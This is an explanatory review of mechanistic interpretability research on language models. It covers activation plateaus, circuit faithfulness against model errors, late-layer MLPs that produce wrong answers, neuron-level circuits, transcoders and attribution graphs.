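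Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for plateaus in GPT-2 Small by rotating the stream at an early layer towards random directions without changing its length. The model's output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed immediately. The plateau around real vectors may occur because a random disturbance spreads over thousands of features and leaves each one below its threshold.

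Another experiment moves gradually from one prompt to another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They saved the streams *A* and *B* at the last token after the first layer, then ran the first prompt with its stream replaced by

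$$A + \alpha(B - A),$$

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At each value they measured how far the final stream had moved from its original position. For this pair, the final stream hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For a pair that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the distance grew almost in a straight line. The researchers suggest that prompts with different meanings lie on separate plateaus, while similar prompts share one.

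Training creates these plateaus. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, the curves were nearly straight for randomly initialised models, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues saw similar results in most of the other model families they tried, with the exception of Gemma. Later work using rotations did find plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

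### Freezing attention or MLPs in GPT-2 Large

A 2025 experiment tested which components produce the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The researchers moved the early residual stream from its value for "The house was big" to its value for "The house was in" and recorded the relative distance to the two endpoints. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump between them sharper.

They then repeated the interpolation with either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs frozen at every layer, replacing each output with its average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing attention barely changed the plateaus, but freezing the MLPs removed them completely.

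The plateaus also persisted in a version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the model's normalisation step. Plateaus therefore don't require LayerNorm, though other components may have taken over whatever it contributed.

The researchers attribute the plateaus to how sensitive MLPs are to their input, which they measured by the size of each MLP's Jacobian. In every layer, sensitivity peaked between the two prompts, around the point where the output jumped. More neurons also switched on or off there. These effects roughly multiply from layer to layer, which explains why the jump sharpens with depth.

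For example, suppose ten equal steps lead from one prompt to the other. Nine keep their length throughout the model, while each of 20 layers makes the remaining step 20% longer. That step ends up 38 times as long as any other and accounts for 81% of the total distance. A plot of relative distance would show two plateaus and a jump, even though no layer had shortened any step.

Suppressing noise means making small disturbances smaller, but a relative plateau can also come from stretching the space between prompts. Freezing the MLPs also removes most of the model's nonlinearity along the path, so one would expect a nearly straight curve. The experiment is good evidence that MLPs produce plateaus in GPT-2 Large, but weaker evidence that they do so by removing noise. Plateaus also seem separate from the steady opposition between neighbouring layers, which GPT-2 lacks.

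### Plateaus without superposition

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of Hänni and colleagues' paper, objected in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report that their results don't require superposition. He argued that they follow from two simpler assumptions:

- **The model behaves correctly on ordinary inputs.** Many slightly different inputs call for the same answer. The same exam question preceded by different worked examples, for instance, produces slightly different streams but should get the same response. A good model must therefore be stable around real activations, though not around artificial ones that it never encounters.
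- **The model reads information along particular directions.** In a space with many dimensions, a random disturbance is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so it changes each reading very little.

Heimersheim agreed that plateaus can't show whether a model uses superposition, but replied that correct behaviour explains why a model should be stable, not how it achieves this. When he disturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd in a further test, random directions no longer differed from directions towards other real activations. The effect therefore seems to depend on the layers in between, not on how the model converts its final stream into probabilities. He still thought that some kind of error correction was necessary, but that it might be as simple as neurons with thresholds.

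The reply is a convincing case for looking for a mechanism, but plateaus alone are still "weak evidence" for the theory, as Hänni and colleagues themselves concede.

### Single features compared with mixtures

If MLPs suppress noise this way, the model should respond more strongly to a disturbance along one feature than to an equally large disturbance spread over two. Suppose a disturbance of size 1 along either of two perpendicular features just reaches that feature's threshold. A disturbance of the same size pointing halfway between them changes each feature by only 0.71, so it reaches neither threshold unless it grows to 1.41. A model that responded only to the overall size of a disturbance would react equally to a disturbance of size 1 in any of these directions.

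Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this mainly in Gemma 2 9B. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 and measured how far it moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. For each pair of directions, they found the rotation at which this movement crossed a fixed threshold, both along each direction alone and along mixtures of the two.

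Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sizes of disturbance that cross the threshold along the two directions separately, measured as the sine of the rotation angle. For a mixture at angle φ between the directions, the required size *s* roughly satisfies

$$\left(\frac{s\cos\varphi}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s\sin\varphi}{s_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

This equation describes a superellipse. When the exponent *p* is 2, the curve is an ordinary ellipse, and mixtures are as effective as single directions after adjusting for differences in sensitivity. As *p* increases, the curve approaches a rectangle, which means each direction has a completely independent threshold. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a disturbance along one of them to have the same effect.

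The researchers looked for candidate features in three ways. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33, covering 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. SAE latents come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break the stream down into a few active directions. MELBO searches for directions that cause the largest change in later layers. The controls included random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and average differences between unrelated prompts.

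| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Extra size needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The last column follows from the formula and shows that the effect is small. Fully independent thresholds would require 41% more. The evidence for MELBO directions is also fairly weak, since the confidence interval almost includes 2.

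The result for contrastive directions is more robust. It held in six model families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi), and the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers varied the layers, the texts and how they measured the response. As they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

Imperfect estimates of the features could explain why the exponents in language models are so low. In a toy denoising network with known features, the true feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those in language models. The toy network differs from a language model in many ways, including its activation function, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't rely much on the exact numbers.

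They argue that error correction in superposition requires an exponent *p* above 2. If *p* is 2, a single matrix with one row and one column per stream dimension describes the model's sensitivity to every direction. Superposition would require singling out more directions than the stream has dimensions, which such a matrix can't do.

But an exponent above 2 doesn't prove superposition, because a model with fewer features than dimensions could also produce one if it had a separate threshold for each feature. The test is therefore stronger evidence for thresholds on particular directions than for computation in superposition. A high exponent also doesn't show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

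The researchers also consider an explanation that doesn't rely on fixed feature directions. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers may move disturbed activations back towards that surface.

### Evidence about MLPs and evidence about whole models

Later work found more direct signs that layers move unusual activations back towards normal ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance. The real activations usually grew longer as they passed through a layer, while the artificial ones often became shorter, which means the layer added a vector that pointed partly against them. After several more layers, the artificial activations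 grew at nearly the same rate as the real ones.

Real activations also lay in separate basins, which are regions where later layers bring nearby points closer together relative to their surroundings. The layers usually stretched a region between two real activations, whereas two artificial activations tended to share a basin. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) had already found that artificial activations made from SAE latents lack the plateaus of real ones. Later layers can therefore treat a vector differently from a real activation even if it matches many statistics of real activations or consists of plausible features.

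Finlayson and colleagues attribute the correction mainly to MLPs, based on their own observations and the GPT-2 Large results. In some experiments, they reduced the influence of attention by removing all context except the beginning-of-text token. The real activations still grew in their characteristic pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on copying information from earlier words. But the attention heads could still read the current position and the beginning-of-text token, so this test doesn't isolate the MLPs.

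Of these experiments, only the one on GPT-2 Large froze attention and MLPs separately, and it measured plateaus between prompts. The 40° plateaus in GPT-2 Small, the superellipse exponents and the shrinking of artificial activations all reflect the combined effect of many layers, including their attention heads. Measuring the exponents again with attention frozen would show whether MLPs alone make the model more sensitive to single features than to mixtures. To show that MLPs suppress noise, researchers would also need to identify false activations on ordinary text and find that MLPs shrink them in absolute terms.

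## Rare inputs and wrong answers that circuits miss

Researchers usually judge circuits by averages over many prompts, so they can miss components that determine only a few answers. Prompts the model gets wrong are therefore a useful extra test, because a circuit that explains the model should make the same mistakes.

### Averages and individual answers

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's on each prompt, averaged over the task. The 87% reported for the indirect-object circuit comes from a coarser measure, which compares only the average logit differences of the circuit and the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls this measure "logit difference recovered".

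The share of a model's average logit difference that a circuit recovers and the average absolute gap between the two can both hide a complete failure on rare prompts. Suppose a model's logit for the right name is 4 higher than its logit for the wrong name on 990 prompts, and 1 lower on the other 10. Its average logit difference is 3.95. A circuit with a difference of 4 on every prompt recovers 101% of that average but reproduces none of the model's errors. The average absolute gap between circuit and model is only 0.05 logits.

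Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore score right and wrong answers separately. If $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}_M$ the model's choice and $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's choice, then

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y).$$

In the example, agreement on correct answers is 100% and agreement on errors is 0%. A circuit reproduces an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model, so giving the correct answer instead counts as a disagreement.

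Agreement on one prompt is weak evidence about the underlying computation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the model on a single input while computing a very different function. Averaging over hundreds of errors reduces this problem, but Zhang and colleagues still treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

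### The indirect-object circuit gets the model's errors right

GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on all of these errors and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right. They compared the hand-built circuit of 26 heads with circuits from three automated methods, which select connections between components. ACDC deletes a connection if the model's output hardly changes without it, EAP-IG ranks connections by their estimated effects, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. All three are designed to match the model's output, whether or not it is correct. The table gives the results under mean ablation.

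| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, built by hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, random guessing would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half, so they usually give the correct name where the model doesn't. The hand-built circuit is slightly more accurate than the model, at about 99.4% compared with 99.1%.

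Small margins explain part of the gap. In many errors, a small change in the logits would reverse the answer, so the researchers paired each error with a correct answer that the model had chosen by nearly the same margin. Agreement was 81.9% on these correct answers and 42.4% on the errors for the EAP-IG circuit, and 94.9% and 14.8% for the hand-built circuit. On a set of difficult science questions, margins explained the whole gap for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Its agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below its 54.9% agreement on errors.

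Comparing right and wrong answers with equally small margins doesn't remove a circuit's bias towards typical behaviour, because the circuit may describe the usual computation and omit what varies between prompts. Suppose the model favours the right name by 3.5 logits on average, and the circuit captures only half of each prompt's difference from that average. A model margin of −0.5 becomes 1.5 in the circuit, and a margin of +0.5 becomes 2.0. The circuit gets both prompts right, so it matches the model's correct answer but misses its error.

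Zhang and colleagues then searched all 144 heads at many positions in the prompt for what the hand-built circuit had left out, and added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. A constant push towards the wrong name, tuned to reduce agreement on correct answers by the same amount, reproduced only 20%. The added heads therefore help determine which prompts go wrong, rather than just making errors more common.

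One cause of the errors was the object being given. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Courtney". Some of the restored heads carry information about "bone". This information changes the output of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the model away from the repeated name, and the name movers then copy "Courtney". With the restored heads, the circuit reproduced the model's errors on 137 more prompts. When the researchers replaced the information from the object with information from "snack", the circuit answered 107 of those prompts correctly. The correct answer doesn't depend on the object, so a circuit that describes how the task should work would naturally leave out the object's influence.

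All the restored components are attention heads. The hand-built circuit keeps every MLP running, and the search did not consider or intervene on any of them, so the experiment could recover the missing errors only by restoring heads. The result is therefore no evidence that the missing computation lies in MLPs. The MLPs already running in the hand-built circuit do help turn the restored information into a wrong answer. For instance, five first-layer heads change the residual stream at the correct name, later MLPs transform it further, and the name movers then attend to that name less.

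### Late MLPs that write the wrong sign

Mistakes in mathematics give more direct evidence about MLPs. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* examines solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise calculates correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus before the third term while expanding the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. Every later step was right, but its answer was 323 instead of 83.

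The main experiments tested five models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on determinants and integration by parts. The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign, then measured the lead at each layer, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70–100% of errors, depending on the model and task. These figures exclude solutions where the final lead was below 2 logits. Correct signs usually emerged just as late, so the timing is not specific to mistakes.

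Direct-path attribution attributed much of the lead to a few late MLPs. To see what each one does, the researchers split its contribution by the sign the model wrote. They call an MLP layer a stamp if it always pushes towards minus, which adds to the lead when the model writes minus and subtracts from it when the model writes plus. An amplifier adds to the lead in both cases. The table shows average contributions on determinant errors, in logits.

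| MLP layer | Model wrote minus | Model wrote plus | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | +1.74 | −0.72 | Stamp |
| Gemma, layer 58 | +2.18 | −0.98 | Stamp |
| Llama, layer 79 | +1.13 | +2.99 | Amplifier |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +0.97 | +1.56 | Amplifier |
| Mistral, layer 39 | +0.18 | −0.14 | Unclear |

Averaging over all 206 Qwen errors would hide much of this, because layer 75's contributions for and against the written sign partly cancel. On average, the layer adds only about 0.5 logits to the lead.

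Qwen also has what the researchers call a rescue layer, the MLP in layer 77, which opposes the stamps most strongly when the model writes plus. They suggest that Qwen wrongly writes minus when nothing opposes its stamps strongly enough. But the layer's contribution depends on the sign the model writes, which may be wrong, so the same push could also support a mistaken plus. The rescue didn't appear in integration by parts, where Qwen wrote minus at the measured position in all 111 solutions.

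Qwen's layer 75 MLP is also a stamp in correct solutions, so it contributes to both correct and wrong minus signs. But Gemma's layer 58 MLP acts as a stamp in determinant errors and as an amplifier in correct determinants. These labels describe an MLP's average contribution on a particular set of prompts, which may change on another set.

Qwen's tendency towards minus exists before the model is trained to act as an assistant. In the pretrained version, the MLP in layer 78 already pushed towards minus whichever sign came next, and later training strengthened this push. One possible cause is that mathematical writing marks negative numbers with a minus but usually leaves positive numbers unmarked. The researchers have not checked this against training data.

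### How much the heads contribute

Because direct credit can mislead, the researchers also ablated heads and MLPs. On held-out problems, ablating a single attention head never lowered a wrong sign's lead by more than 0.45 logits. Removing the sign component from five MLP layers at once lowered it by 4.25 logits on Llama's determinants, 7.09 on its integrals and 2.52 on Qwen's determinants. Doing the same to random sets of five layers lowered it by less than 0.7 logits on average in each case.

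However, comparing one head with five MLP layers is unfair. In the models other than Llama, removing the sign component from any single MLP layer also lowered the lead by less than 0.7 logits. Removing all the attention heads in Qwen's layer 77 at once is a fairer test, and it corrected none of 147 determinant errors.

Attention matters more in Gemma than the main result suggests. On integrals, jointly removing the late heads that favour the wrong sign lowered that sign's lead by 0.80 logits, compared with 0.91 for removing the identified MLPs' sign components. In Mistral and Phi-4, removing the identified MLPs' contributions had little average effect on errors. The causal evidence that late MLPs write the wrong sign is therefore strong for Llama and Qwen but much weaker for Gemma, Mistral and Phi-4.

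Gemma's late heads had almost no direct effect on the sign, but zeroing one head in layer 60 lowered the lead on integrals by 0.45 logits, and zeroing another raised it by 0.51. The researchers conclude that these heads act through the MLPs that follow them. The results fit that conclusion, but the researchers did not isolate that path. If they are right, part of the direct effect attributed to the MLPs comes from the heads' output.

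The opposite happened in Phi-4. A head in layer 36 had a direct effect of 2.89 logits on determinants, more than any MLP layer in that model. Zeroing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and a repeat of the experiment showed no effect.

### Steering the sign, and why Phi-4 resists

If late MLPs write the sign along one direction, reversing that part of their output should change what the model writes. Let $\hat{d}$ be the normalised difference between the unembedding vectors for minus and plus. The researchers changed the output *h* of two late MLPs to

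$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}.$$

Setting α to 1 removes the sign component, and setting α to 3 reverses the component and doubles its size. The table gives the percentage of signs that changed at α = 3, with determinants before the slash and integrals after it.

| Model | Wrong minus becomes plus | Correct minus becomes plus | Correct plus becomes minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39 / 54 | 59 / 37 | 10 / 0 |
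| Mistral-Small-24B | 34 / 76 | 63 / 75 | 79 / 93 |
| Phi-4 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 / 81 | 95 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28 / 37 | 42 / 0 | 0 / no cases |

The intervention mostly removes minus signs, whether right or wrong, so it can't be used to repair the models. A random change of the same size altered only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs, but this is a weak control because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to $\hat{d}$ and would hardly affect the choice between plus and minus.

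Phi-4 resists steering partly because it favours the wrong sign so strongly. On determinant errors, the wrong sign's median lead was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Steering reduced the lead to about 58% of its original value, so a lead of 17.8 would fall to about 10 and the model would still write minus.

About 15 late MLPs also contribute to Phi-4's sign, and the two that the researchers steered account for only 19% of the MLPs' positive direct credit on determinants. Replacing all 15 with their average outputs lowered the lead by 1.34 logits. Self-repair may partly explain why the drop was so small, and attention may also carry part of the signal. Direct credit alone greatly overstated how much the wrong sign depended on these MLPs.

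*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* also proposes that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers. Llama doesn't fit this well, because its layer 79 is the clearest amplifier, yet steering changed 81% of the model's wrong minus signs on integrals. The size of the lead and the number of layers that support it explain the differences better.

### Failures that one MLP causes

The sign experiments changed MLP outputs along one direction. Li, Liu and colleagues (*Reachability Is Not Realization*, 2026) instead silenced whole MLPs to see whether models stopped making particular errors. They collected multiple-choice questions for which a model ranked the correct option highest when scoring the options but generated a wrong answer. In each of six cases, they silenced one MLP. They also silenced the attention in the same layer, and tested the effect of silencing the MLP on other questions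 that the model normally answered correctly.

| Model and question set | Failures repaired, MLP silenced | Failures repaired, attention silenced | Correct answers broken, MLP silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, LogiQA | 90.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B, LogiQA | 85.9% | 23.6% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B QAT, LogiQA | 83.1% | 4.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, PIQA | 87.5% | 17.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 67.6% | 33.8% | 1.3% |
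| Llama 3.1 8B after pruning, PIQA | 92.0% | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Only the last model had been pruned, meaning that some of its weights had been deleted. Damage from pruning therefore can't explain the other five failures.

Few correct answers on PIQA changed, which suggests the intervention did more than reverse answers. Reversal alone would repair any failure, since each question has only two options, but it would also break the correct answers. In six cases, four of them from the table, the researchers shifted activations in one direction and corrected 42.5–97.5% of failures. Shifting them the opposite way made the model fail on 10–97.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly.

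Sometimes only a small part of the MLP was responsible for the failure. In four of the six cases in the table, 32 selected units accounted for at least 87.5% of the repair from silencing the whole MLP. In the other two, they accounted for only 5.6% and 34.3%, so a short list of units doesn't always explain the failure.

The researchers studied a selected group of failures. The mismatch between scoring and generating answers appeared in only 27 of the 284 model-task combinations they surveyed. The results show that one MLP can cause many errors of a particular kind, but not how often MLPs cause errors in general.

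An average score could also hide how important such an MLP is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are failures like those in Gemma 4 12B, and the model answers the other 900 correctly. At the rates in the table, silencing the MLP would correct about 86 of the wrong answers and make 108 of the right ones wrong. Accuracy would fall by only 2.2 percentage points, even though about 194 answers would change.

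### MLPs can cause errors or correct them

Late MLPs can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. In Llama 3.2 3B, applying the unembedding to the residual stream gave "10" as the leading number after layers 24 and 25, but the MLP in layer 26 changed it to "14". A linear probe could still recover the count with high accuracy. The probe may have read the final token's position, which also increases with the length of the list, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model had counted the words.

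In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found something similar when models counted letters in words. The MLPs in the last two layers, and sometimes attention heads in the last layer, lowered the probability of the correct count.

Late MLPs do not always suppress the right answer, though. When Qwen3-4B classified time horizons as short or long, the MLPs in layers 27, 28 and 31 favoured the correct answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had suspected that late MLPs were suppressing it, but patching did not support the idea.

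Late computation can also correct an earlier mistake. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) found cases across 17 models where the middle layers favoured a wrong answer and later layers changed it to the right one. Comparing whole layers can't show whether the MLPs or the attention heads made the correction.

The evidence for MLPs' role is stronger for wrong answers than for rare inputs, because some of the errors studied are common. Phi-4 solved only 11% of the determinant problems, and Qwen-2.5-72B only 20%. The indirect-object errors are rare, but that experiment restored only heads. To test whether MLPs also determine the output in such cases, researchers would need a circuit that leaves out some MLP neurons, and would then search for the neurons that bring back the model's particular mistakes.

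## How much of an MLP can now be explained

Researchers need units smaller than a whole MLP layer to leave part of the layer out of a circuit or to explain the part that stays in. They have tried the model's neurons, wide substitute networks that imitate the MLP, and pieces of the MLP's weight matrices, each of which leaves a different part of the computation unexplained.

### Circuits made of single neurons

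Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so many researchers had turned to the directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons were about as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE directions.

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which made neurons look worse. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, before the model multiplies them by the neurons' output vectors, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suspect that the activation function makes features more likely to line up with neurons, as Elhage and colleagues had expected, and that nothing similar makes features line up with the coordinates of the output. Ranking neurons with RelP instead of integrated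 gradients closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs.

To test a circuit, the researchers kept its neurons, replaced all other MLP neurons with their averages, and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms. If $m_M$ is the full model's logit difference, $m_C$ the circuit's and $m_\varnothing$ the value with every MLP neuron averaged, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing}.$$

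If the values were 4 for the model, 3.7 for the circuit and 1 for the fully averaged MLPs, faithfulness would be (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. About 100 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough to control agreement, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on new sentences.

The attention heads are not part of these circuits and keep running, whereas the indirect-object test kept every MLP running. The score therefore covers only the part of the preference that disappears when the MLP neurons are averaged. The sentences also followed four fixed patterns, such as "The secretaries near the cars", so the result is only weak evidence about agreement in ordinary text.

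Arora and colleagues applied the same method to a question that takes two steps, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one that promotes saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

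This is good evidence that the model computes the state before the capital. The account is still partial, because it describes 23 neurons but not the 234 others with high scores. The search also dropped every neuron that contributed less than 0.5% of the total to be explained, and the researchers removed 12 more by hand.

Finding the important neurons doesn't explain what they respond to. Researchers usually describe a neuron from the text just before the tokens that activate it most. A follow-up by the same group, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether that text is enough. It took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, found the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly, and traced the activation back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the activation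 came from tokens further back.

ADAG therefore describes groups of neurons by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they promote. A description's score depends on how well a second model can use it to predict those effects. On the capitals questions, predictions from automatic descriptions of what the groups promote had an average correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects, compared with 0.65 for human labels. For the input tokens, both scored about 0.78. The comparison favours the automatic descriptions somewhat, because the method generates several for each group and keeps the one with the best score.

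### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces an MLP with a much wider network in which few units are active at once. Researchers call these units features. Each feature *i* has an encoder vector $e_i$ that it reads and a decoder vector $d_i$ that it writes:

$$z_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad T(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i + c .$$

This has the same form as an ordinary MLP, but the training objective is different. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders to minimise

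$$\lVert m(x) - T(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the real MLP's output. The first term penalises errors in imitating the MLP, and the second penalises activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a worse imitation.

An SAE, by contrast, learns to reproduce the vector it receives, so it doesn't show how an MLP turns its input into its output. This matters if MLPs often cancel what earlier layers wrote, because an SAE trained on the residual stream after the MLP would describe only what remains.

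Transcoders also separate what depends on the prompt from what doesn't. If feature *i* in one layer feeds feature *j* in a later layer at the same position, its contribution is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The activation $z_i(x)$ changes with the prompt, while the dot product is a fixed connection strength. If the strength is 0.5 and the activation is 2, feature *i* adds 1 to the input of feature *j*. Feature *i* adds nothing on a prompt where it is inactive, but the connection is still visible in the weights. For paths through an attention head, the contribution also depends on the attention weights.

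Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what some features do without reading any text that activates them. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, they traced its connections back to features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

The fixed connections are harder to use across a whole model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect on real text. Weighting each connection by how often its features are active together can filter these out. But the weights then depend on the data again, and the method handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active with it.

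A few sparse features can preserve more of an MLP's effect on a task than the same number of neurons. In the greater-than task, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the transcoder features whose activations varied most between prompts in one late MLP, and zeroed the rest. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the model's preference for later years than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced that preference. This feature raised the logits of all years about equally, so it may reflect an imperfection in the transcoder. Even the complete transcoder didn't fully match the original MLP.

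### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended the idea to a whole model with a cross-layer transcoder. A feature still reads the stream at one layer, but it can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The imitation of the MLP in layer *l* is

$$\hat{m}_l = \sum_{l' \le l}\sum_i z_{l',i}\, d_{l',i \to l},$$

with a separate decoder vector for each layer the feature writes to. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

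An attribution graph shows how features contribute to the output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens, and its edges are the contributions between them. To make these contributions additive, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scale at their values on that prompt.

In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features estimate the size of the sum while others work out its last digit. One group responds when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers inverted the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But when they inverted the features for the final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would give 92. The model does seem to compute the sum's size and last digit separately, but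 the graph doesn't predict every answer.

The graph also shows why a model may need several steps for such a simple sum. A single feature can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, because it applies a threshold to separate contributions from each. Write $h(a,b)$ for its input before the threshold. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6, not 5. Features for particular pairs of digits provide the missing intermediate step.

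### Error terms and how to score them

The replacements never imitate the MLPs exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of the tokens they tested. The match is probably better on ordinary text, because they tested only difficult tokens, which the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

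Errors grow as they pass through successive layers. For a particular prompt, researchers therefore usually add back whatever the transcoder missed. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement, which uses the transcoder's outputs alone, from a local one, which restores the real MLP outputs by adding the reconstruction error. The error term is

$$\varepsilon_l = m_l - \hat{m}_l .$$

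In an attribution graph, each error term is a node that contributes to later nodes but receives no input, so the graph can't show what caused the error. The local replacement model always reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, because the error terms supply everything the features miss, so an exact match isn't evidence that the features explain the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues instead score how much of the graph depends on errors. They take the absolute value of every contribution and scale the inputs to each node to sum to one. The completeness score is the share of these inputs that doesn't come from errors, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens only through features.

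Suppose an output receives 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error, and that feature receives 60% from a token and 40% from another error. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For completeness, the output node has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.7, so the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.66 .$$

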